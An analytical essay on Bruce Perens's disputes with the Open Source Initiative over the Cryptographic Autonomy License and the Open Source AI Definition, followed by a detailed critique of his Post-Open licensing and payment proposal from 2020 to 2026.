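By 2018 Perens was again reviewing licences for the OSI as a volunteer, and had just spent a whole day on three submissions from the European Space Agency. He also ran for one of two individual seats on the board. In his candidate statement he promised to reach ordinary people, who use open source every day without knowing it, and to resist companies that claim to speak for open source while working against it. He compared these companies to "loggers who claim to speak for the trees". He told voters he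 would continue the work whether or not they elected him, and he did not win a seat.

Less than two years later he resigned his membership over the Cryptographic Autonomy License (CAL). The lawyer Van Lindberg had written it for Holo, a platform for applications that run on their users' own computers instead of a central server. The CAL is a copyleft licence that also covers data. Anyone who uses CAL software to provide a service must give its users a free copy of their own data in a common format, and may not use encryption keys or other technical means to deny them control of that data.

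Holo's co-founder Arthur Brock argued that users must be the only people who control their private keys. A key proves who someone is on such a network, so a developer who holds a user's key can act in that user's name. Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative Co-Founder Bruce Perens Resigns* quotes The Register on Lindberg's broader argument that many people want to own their data and not have a cloud provider control their computing. A photo service's source code is of little use to someone who wants to leave if the service keeps all the photos.

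Perens called this "a good goal" but said people would now need a lawyer to understand the licence and to respond to their users. Under the GPL, someone who only runs a program has no duties. Even the AGPL, which Perens recommends, requires the operator of a network service to share source code only if the operator has changed the program. But a chess club that runs unaltered CAL software for its members has to work out which data belongs to whom and hand it over. Perens thought a licence with such duties did not respect the freedom to run software.

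Perens's own definition offers little support for his objection. None of its ten points requires that people be able to run a program without conditions. The closest is point 6, which forbids excluding fields of activity, and the CAL excludes none. The OSI could therefore approve the license without contradicting the definition, and its board did so in February 2020. Perens had a reasonable point about the burden on small operators, but he was objecting to a gap in the OSD.

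He also objected to the process. On 2 January 2020 he told an OSI mailing list that the organisation was "rather enthusiastically headed toward accepting" the licence, and added, "Fine, do it without me, please." An unnamed figure in the community accused Lindberg of lobbying directors in private. Lindberg denied this and said he had discussed only procedure with the directors outside the public lists.

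Perens wanted programmers to stop inventing licences. In a plan he called "Coherent Open Source", authors of new work would choose from three: the AGPL, the more permissive LGPL, and the permissive Apache licence. Code under these can be combined, though in some cases the result has to carry the stricter licence. A programmer who mixes code has to know whether each pair of licences is compatible, and a hundred licences make 4,950 pairs, while three licences make only three. Perens admitted that the plan's main drawback was that older projects under version 2 of the GPL alone would not fit in easily.

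In January 2026, after giving up his membership, Perens was again commenting on an OSI list, this time about a proposed licence that borrowed heavily from the GPL. In *Draft for discussion* (2026), he warned the licence's author that the GPL's terms prohibit altering its text, and asked to see only the new parts because he did not want to spend hours comparing the two licences.

### What is the source code of an AI system?

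Perens's next dispute with the OSI concerned machine learning. To build a system such as a chatbot, developers run training software over a huge collection of text or images. The software adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the system gives useful answers. The finished system needs only the parameters and a program that uses them. Point 2 of the OSD requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, but nobody writes the parameters by hand.

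The OSI consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries and approved the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developers must release the parameters, the training code and the code that prepared the data. They must also give enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may lawfully pass on. For publicly visible data and data for sale, they must say where to get it. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as patient records.

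Perens thinks the whole project was a mistake. He told Cassel (2024) in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that the OSD "can be applied to AI" and that the OSI should have published a procedure for doing so. He considers the training data to be the source code, even when a system keeps learning and its source code therefore keeps growing. The news site FOSS Force reports that he has since written a post to show how easily the OSD applies to AI.

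If training data is source code, point 2 requires developers to publish it, and points 1 and 3 require them to let others redistribute and change it. The remaining points still apply to the licence. Meta's Llama 2 would fail the definition even if Meta published all its data, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. A model trained on hospital records that nobody may publish would also fail, however permissive its licence.

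The OSI rejects the comparison with source code. It argues that programmers write the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild it from source, whereas even the developers of a large model may be unable to repeat its training exactly. People who modify a model often start from the trained parameters rather than the data. The Linux news site LWN quoted OSI director Thierry Carrez as saying the goal was to replicate the success of open source in AI, not "to simply translate the OSD".

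The OSI's stronger argument is legal. European copyright law allows developers to train on some protected works but not to distribute copies of them. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* cites the Pile, the dataset used to train a set of models called Pythia. The Pile went offline after a copyright complaint, but it appears to be legal to share in Japan. Under Perens's rule, Pythia might be open source only in Japan. Some training methods never gather the data in one place, so there is no dataset to release.

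But the OSI's own rules undermine its claim that data is not source code. Its list of what people need to modify a system includes all the training data that developers can legally share. That requirement makes sense only if the data is part of the preferred form for making changes. So the OSI largely accepts Perens's principle but makes an exception for data that developers can't legally share. The OSD has no such exception, and Perens and others made none for KDE, although its developers had no right to relicense the Qt library.

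The missing data also matters in practice. The OSI says that a hospital could use the description of another hospital's records to build a similar dataset from its own patients. It could then train a comparable model, but without the original data it could not find the mislabelled scan that makes the original model miss a tumour. Kühn (2024) objects that the OSAID does not let the public reproduce the scientific process of building a system. The Free Software Foundation says that using a medical model with private training data may be ethically excusable, but it won't call the model free.

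An open data rule would exclude many models. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum discussion *Training data access* predicted that it would leave few beyond toys and research projects. That objection is now weaker. The OSI's own *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) cites new open datasets and models from the research institute Ai2 that train entirely on open data. Pythia and Ai2's OLMo were among the five systems that passed the OSI's trial of the definition, and the OSI describes the datasets behind both as open. So the best-known models that qualify have hardly needed the exception for secret data. Perens has the better case on the meaning of "source code", but he has yet to address datasets that are legal in one country and not in another.

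His other objections are weaker. He warned Cassel that a second definition would encourage others, such as a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies dislike, and perhaps eventually one for each company. Amanda Brock, who runs the British organisation OpenUK, later told FOSS Force that a report sponsored by Meta had used invented definitions of open source software and open source AI, and she blamed the OSAID. But Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in 2023, a year before the OSAID existed, so companies evidently did not need the OSI's example.

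In 2025 Perens added that the "main problem is memory". He argued that if a system remembers a conversation, its user becomes an open source contributor, and many users would rather keep their conversations private. Users become contributors only if their conversations become part of what the developers release. Many chatbots store what they remember separately for each user, without changing the model's parameters. If developers do train a released model on conversations, Perens's own rule is harsher than the OSAID, because he would require them to publish the conversations as source code. The OSAID would let them describe the data if they could not lawfully share it.

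His claim that the OSAID has not stopped companies from misusing the term is better supported. The OSI acknowledged in its 2025 report that many people still use "open source AI" for systems that release only their weights. The OSI has been considering changes to the definition. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) announced a talk on recommendations to the board for an updated version. In October 2026 the OSI scheduled small meetings in Raleigh and Barcelona, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited participants to help shape the definition's future. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. When the OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December, its website still listed version 1.0.

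## The Post-Open proposal: payment, licence terms and objections, 2020–2026

### What Perens wanted to fix

In August 2020, the same year he gave up his OSI membership, Perens gave a talk at Debian's annual conference called *What comes after Open Source?* (2020), and said he had worked out the answer. In his view, the movement had won over companies but not ordinary people, who still used proprietary software, and the income had gone to businesses that exploited the developers. He said there were too many licences, they had loopholes, and developers could not afford to sue anyone who broke them.

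One of his examples was OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on. By his account, one person maintained it until 2014, when a serious flaw called Heartbleed was discovered and industry finally offered money. The European Commission's *Annex C* (2022), part of a study by the consultancy Deloitte, draws on the talk and on interviews with Perens. It reports his complaint that developers who keep the world running are "supplicants" who must beg for jobs or donations.

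He was blunter at a London conference in February 2024, where he called open source "a great corporate welfare programme" whose users are the richest companies in the world (Fay, 2024, *Open Source pioneer Perens says it's time to contemplate a Post-Open world*). Companies also spent heavily on trying to comply with the licences. ITPro reported that he had just met someone from a compliance department that cost $7 million a year.

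### Red Hat's source code

Perens also told the conference that a third of paid-for Linux systems came with a "GPL circumvention". He meant terms like those of Red Hat, which sells its Linux distribution by subscription. Much of the system is under the GPL, so customers may pass on the source code they receive, but Red Hat's terms let it end the subscription of a customer who does. This mattered less while Red Hat also published the code for everyone, which other groups used to build free copies of the system. In June 2023 Red Hat restricted that code to customers and left the public with CentOS Stream, where it prepares future releases.

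Perens had made the same argument against Open Source Security, saying that customers are not really free to share code if they will lose their updates for doing so. Red Hat responded that it contributes its improvements to the original projects, and that companies which merely rebuild its product add nothing. No court has settled the question.

FOSS Force's *Is Bruce Perens' Post Open License Necessary?* suggests that open source can look after itself, and describes AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, two free replacements for Red Hat's system, as the community's response to Red Hat's 2023 restrictions. But both projects began before then, after Red Hat ended an earlier free version, and both had published releases by 2021. The restrictions made free copies harder to produce, but both projects survived, AlmaLinux by giving up exact copying and Rocky Linux by getting the code through other channels.

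### Six years of drafts

Under the rough plan of 2020 and 2021, several payment processors would collect fees, the developers of each project would sign their own agreement, and any of them could sue a company that didn't pay. Perens has since given nearly all of this work to one non-profit, the Post-Open Administration. *Design organisations not licences* (2024) concludes that the model is not really about licensing, and Perens more or less agreed. When he published the first licence draft, he admitted that he had not worked out how to structure the Administration "so that people can trust it".

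| Date | Document or statement | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to June 2021 | Conference talk and interviews | A share of revenue from the uses that cost money; no rate |
| February 2024 | London keynote | A fraction of "end user revenue", above a threshold of perhaps $5 million |
| March to May 2024 | First licence draft, then a revision | 1 percent of revenue above the $5 million threshold |
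| 1 August 2024 | Paid Contract, version 0.02 | A flat 1 percent of revenue |
| December 2024 | Answers to Slashdot's readers | A rate that rises with revenue to at most 1 percent |
| 20 January 2025 | Operating Agreement, version 0.3 | No rate; the Administration may waive or negotiate fees for a time |

None of these texts is final. In April 2024 Perens told a Linux mailing list that the licence was still in "crayon", meaning no lawyer had drafted it. On his blog he warned developers not to apply either version to their work. By December a law firm had joined the project without charge. The Post Open Administration's *Post Open Operating Agreement* (2025), the contract for developers, still describes its terms as "only proposals".

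FOSS Force reported in September 2025 that Perens was still working on the scheme. No final licence has appeared since, no program is known to use one, and no company is known to have paid. A company would be rash to sign now, because under a clause that Perens (2024) posted to the same list, each revised draft takes effect immediately. After a final version, companies would get up to a year to adjust to changes.

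### Who would pay

Companies would pay if they have more than $5 million in annual revenue, include the software in a product they sell, or want to keep their changes to it private. A two-person firm that sells a device containing a Post-Open program would owe money. Yet in his interview with Slashdot, Perens said that everyone below $5 million gets the software for free.

The Post Open Administration's *Post-Open Paid Contract* (2024) sets the fee at 1 percent of the past year's revenue, prorated for a company that joined partway through. A company with $20 million in revenue that belonged for 146 days, or 40 percent of the year, would owe $80,000, which is 1 percent of $8 million.

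The flat rate creates a jump in fees at the threshold. A company with $4.9 million in revenue could use the software internally for free, while one with $5.1 million would owe $51,000. The rising rate that Perens described in December 2024 could remove the jump, but he has not published the scale of rates.

A reader on Slashdot objected that 1 percent of revenue is far more than most businesses would gain from the software, and that the fee should apply only to revenue the software helps to earn. A hypothetical supermarket chain with sales of $1 billion and a profit of $20 million would owe $10 million, half its profit, even if it ran only one Post-Open program.

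Perens charges a share of revenue rather than profit because companies can hide profits. In the film industry, he recalled, people said that "if your film makes a profit, you're doing your books wrong". That doesn't explain why he counts sales unrelated to the software. His 2021 plan counted only revenue from the uses it charged for. The newer rule is easier to apply, since nobody has to work out how many sales a program contributed to, but under it low-margin businesses pay far too much.

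Perens does not expect today's largest companies to join, but he hopes that small companies will build on the software while it is free and start paying as they grow. According to a passage from his website, quoted by another Slashdot reader, IBM may never sign because it would owe $60 million a year, 1 percent of $6 billion. IBM's revenue is actually more than $60 billion, so the fee would be over $600 million. A company that publishes enough Post-Open software will owe nothing, according to the same passage, but Perens has not said how he would value its contributions.

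### The accountant and the monthly report

A paying company would send its fee and a usage report to an outside accounting firm within 120 days of the end of its financial year. The report would list the Post-Open programs the company used, how many copies it sold or ran, and how many people used each one. The accounting firm would give only totals to the Administration, which would publish the names of paying companies but not what they paid. If a dispute arose, the accounting firm would have to show the company's figures to the court and the other parties.

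When a reader asked how anyone would check a private company's revenue, Perens suggested an audit, or letting the accountant see the company's tax filings. He had not yet discussed with his lawyers what to do about companies that "outright lie". A company pays the same whichever programs it lists in its usage report, so it has little reason to lie there but also little reason to count carefully, even though developers' income depends on the count.

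Companies that offer the software as an online service must send the Administration their customers' names and addresses about once a month, although Perens promised in London that compliance would be "once and done for the year". The contract also requires them to tell each customer to join either the paid contract or a free one, depending on the customer's revenue. The list does not go through the accountant, and the confidentiality agreement does not cover it.

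### From the fee to the programmer

The Administration would first deduct its operating costs and a reserve, which may take up to half of gross revenue. It would divide the rest among programs according to how much paying companies use them, then divide each program's share among its contributors according to the records in git, the system that logs who changed each line of code. The algorithm is unfinished, so the following figures are invented.

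Suppose companies pay $10 million in a year. The Administration spends $2 million on its operations and puts $3 million in reserve, which leaves $5 million to divide among developers. If a backup program accounts for 2 percent of all use, it earns $100,000, and a programmer credited with 30 percent of its code gets $30,000. If the Administration paid someone $5,000 to repair a security hole in her code, it could deduct that and send her $25,000. The agreement sets no minimum share for developers. With the largest permitted reserve, only $3 million would be left, and she would get $13,000 after the same deduction.

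The hard part is measuring use and contribution. Someone has to decide whether a program in a million cheap thermostats counts for more than one that runs a bank. A programmer who deletes 500 bad lines may do more good than one who adds 5,000. Perens would at first pay only for code and documentation, and leave designers and others for later. He concedes that the division "won't ever be 100% fair", but points out that most contributors now get nothing. That is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect fairness, but developers still can't tell how much they would be paid.

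Some of the money would also return to big companies, because employees who write code at work would mark it so that their employer receives the payment. In a project staffed mainly by a large company's engineers, that company would collect most of the project's income. This is fair to an employer that paid for the work, but it limits how much the scheme can help unpaid developers.

The scheme does even less for ordinary users, although Perens's first complaint in 2020 was that they were neglected. A program that only households use would earn nothing, because only use by paying companies counts. In London he spoke of setting aside some money for user software, but the Operating Agreement has no such provision.

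### Contract, copyright and dual licensing

Open source licences rely mainly on copyright, which does not cover every use of a program. Perens wants users to accept a contract before they copy the program from disk into a computer's memory. The contract could forbid or charge for things that copyright law permits. In 2021, for example, he wanted companies to pay if they sold support for software that others had written.

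A contract binds only people who agree to it, which is the weak point in Perens's plan for users who don't pay. In 2021 he expected them to consent passively, but a court might doubt that someone who never saw the terms had accepted them. The paid contract has an advantage in court because a company that broke it would owe a definite sum, whereas a contract claim over free software is worth little, as Jacobsen's lawyers knew.

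Existing projects could join by dual licensing, adding the Post-Open licence to their present one. Companies with a paid contract would have to use the software under the Post-Open licence. They would pay no more, since they already owe their percentage, but the project would get a share. Companies without a contract could still use the program for free under its open source licence, so the more projects join this way, the less a company needs to sign. Perens is counting on support, security checks and help with new laws to make the contract worth buying.

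Peter Zaitsev, a co-founder of the database company Percona, liked the experiment but told Fay that it was "not very compatible with existing open source". Programs usually contain many components written by other people. Post-Open software can include code under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, but not GPL code unless its owners also adopt the Post-Open licence. Perens says relicensing is usually possible even when some developers are opposed, unresponsive or dead, but he offered to explain the method only in private.

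Post-Open software does not meet the Open Source Definition (OSD), and the draft licence forbids calling it open source. Charging companies that sell the software in their products breaks point 1 of the OSD, and treating large companies differently breaks point 5. Limits on business use and AI training break point 6. Requiring some recipients to enter a contract breaks point 7, which gives every recipient the same rights without a further agreement. According to the European Commission, Perens still hoped in 2021 to keep the rule against discriminating between users. He gave it up when he set a revenue threshold.

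### Identity, votes, pay and lawsuits

The January 2025 agreement requires much more of developers than an open source project does. Contributors must prove who they are, let the Administration investigate whether anyone is improperly influencing them, and accept that it may report their identity to governments. They must also cooperate with investigations and waive any right not to incriminate themselves.

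Perens defends the identity checks with the case of XZ Utils, a compression program. Fake users pressured its maintainer until he accepted a helper, who planted a back door that came to light in 2024. Identity checks might have exposed that helper. Perens has made no comparable case for the waiver, and few volunteers would give up a constitutional right to contribute.

To vote, a member must have contributed more than 20,000 lines of human-written code or documentation, or work that the Administration judges equivalent. Members must vote in their own interest, not their employer's. Elections start the year after the Administration reaches 1,000 voting members. Until then an appointed board governs, though Perens has called Post-Open a "developer-controlled organization".

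The pay rules are stricter than those of many non-profits. Executives may earn at most 1.5 times the top salary of the US government's senior civil servants, or about $333,000 on the 2024 scale, and directors a quarter of that. Perens had complained about Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which he had heard paid its leader $7 million in one year. The cap partly addresses a reader's fear that managers would use up the money, but there is no limit on how many people the Administration employs.

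The Administration could also sue companies on its contributors' behalf, even over old violations of an open source licence, and contributors could not normally settle separately. Before suing, it would give the company at least one chance to become a paying customer. A company that had broken the GPL might then pay the Administration without giving its own customers the source code.

### AI training and AI-assisted code

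A Slashdot reader asked whether Perens worried that AI, which was "already writing decent code", would make the project redundant. Perens said he did, and that the licence already prevented anyone from using the software to train AI. The draft licence seems to have been less strict, since a May post on the social network Nostr by rossbates (2024) described it as banning training unless the developer releases the resulting model under the same terms.

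If that reading is right and Perens did not tighten the clause later in the year, the licence permits AI training under a condition much like copyleft. A company that sells access to a secret model would find the condition as bad as a ban, but a university that publishes its models could accept it. Neither version addresses the reader's worry, because an AI system trained on other code could still write a replacement for a Post-Open program.

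The Operating Agreement also forbids contributors from submitting AI-generated code or using AI-assisted tools to write code or bug reports. The Post Open Administration gives three reasons: much AI output may not qualify for copyright, it may infringe someone else's copyright, and it may contain faults that are hard to see. The ban would also protect the payout, since a programmer could otherwise generate thousands of lines to claim a larger share.

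But AI assistance is now routine in professional programming and built into many common code editors. Banning it entirely would turn away many of the developers Perens wants to pay, and the Administration would struggle to detect violations. The ban makes least sense for bug reports, because the copyright argument hardly applies to them and a contributor who found a dangerous flaw with an AI tool could not report it without breaking the agreement. The agreement already lets contributors include AI-generated code from before they joined if they label it, but they earn no payment for it. Perens could apply this more workable rule to new code.

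### The loss of freedom

Krzysztof Siewicz, the Free Software Foundation's licensing manager, told FOSS Force he agreed that some important free programs lack maintenance and that some developers struggle to earn a living from them. He compared the Administration to the collecting societies that distribute royalties to musicians and thought it "not a bad idea as such", although such societies often have trouble dividing money fairly and openly.

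His main warning was that as more companies paid, fewer users would receive source code and the right to change it. He thought Post-Open worked like "selling exceptions", in which a copyright owner lets a company pay to escape the conditions of a free licence. Under the Post-Open contract, a router maker could pay its 1 percent and keep secret the changes that the GPL would require it to share with its buyers. Those buyers would lose their right to the changed code, even though Perens had set out to help ordinary people.

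Perens has replied to the general complaint but not to this case. When a Slashdot reader feared that Post-Open would undermine free software, Perens replied that the reader was defending a philosophy from 1983 and that "we've learned a lot since then", and invited the reader to join as "loyal opposition". He told another reader that open source and free software projects could carry on as before.

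Siewicz pointed out that a collecting society does not need to take away users' freedom. A government could guarantee users' rights in software by law and require payment to the authors, as some European countries do for private copying of music. That would need new legislation, which Perens wants to avoid. However, he has not explained why companies that pay developers should also get the right to withhold source code from their customers.
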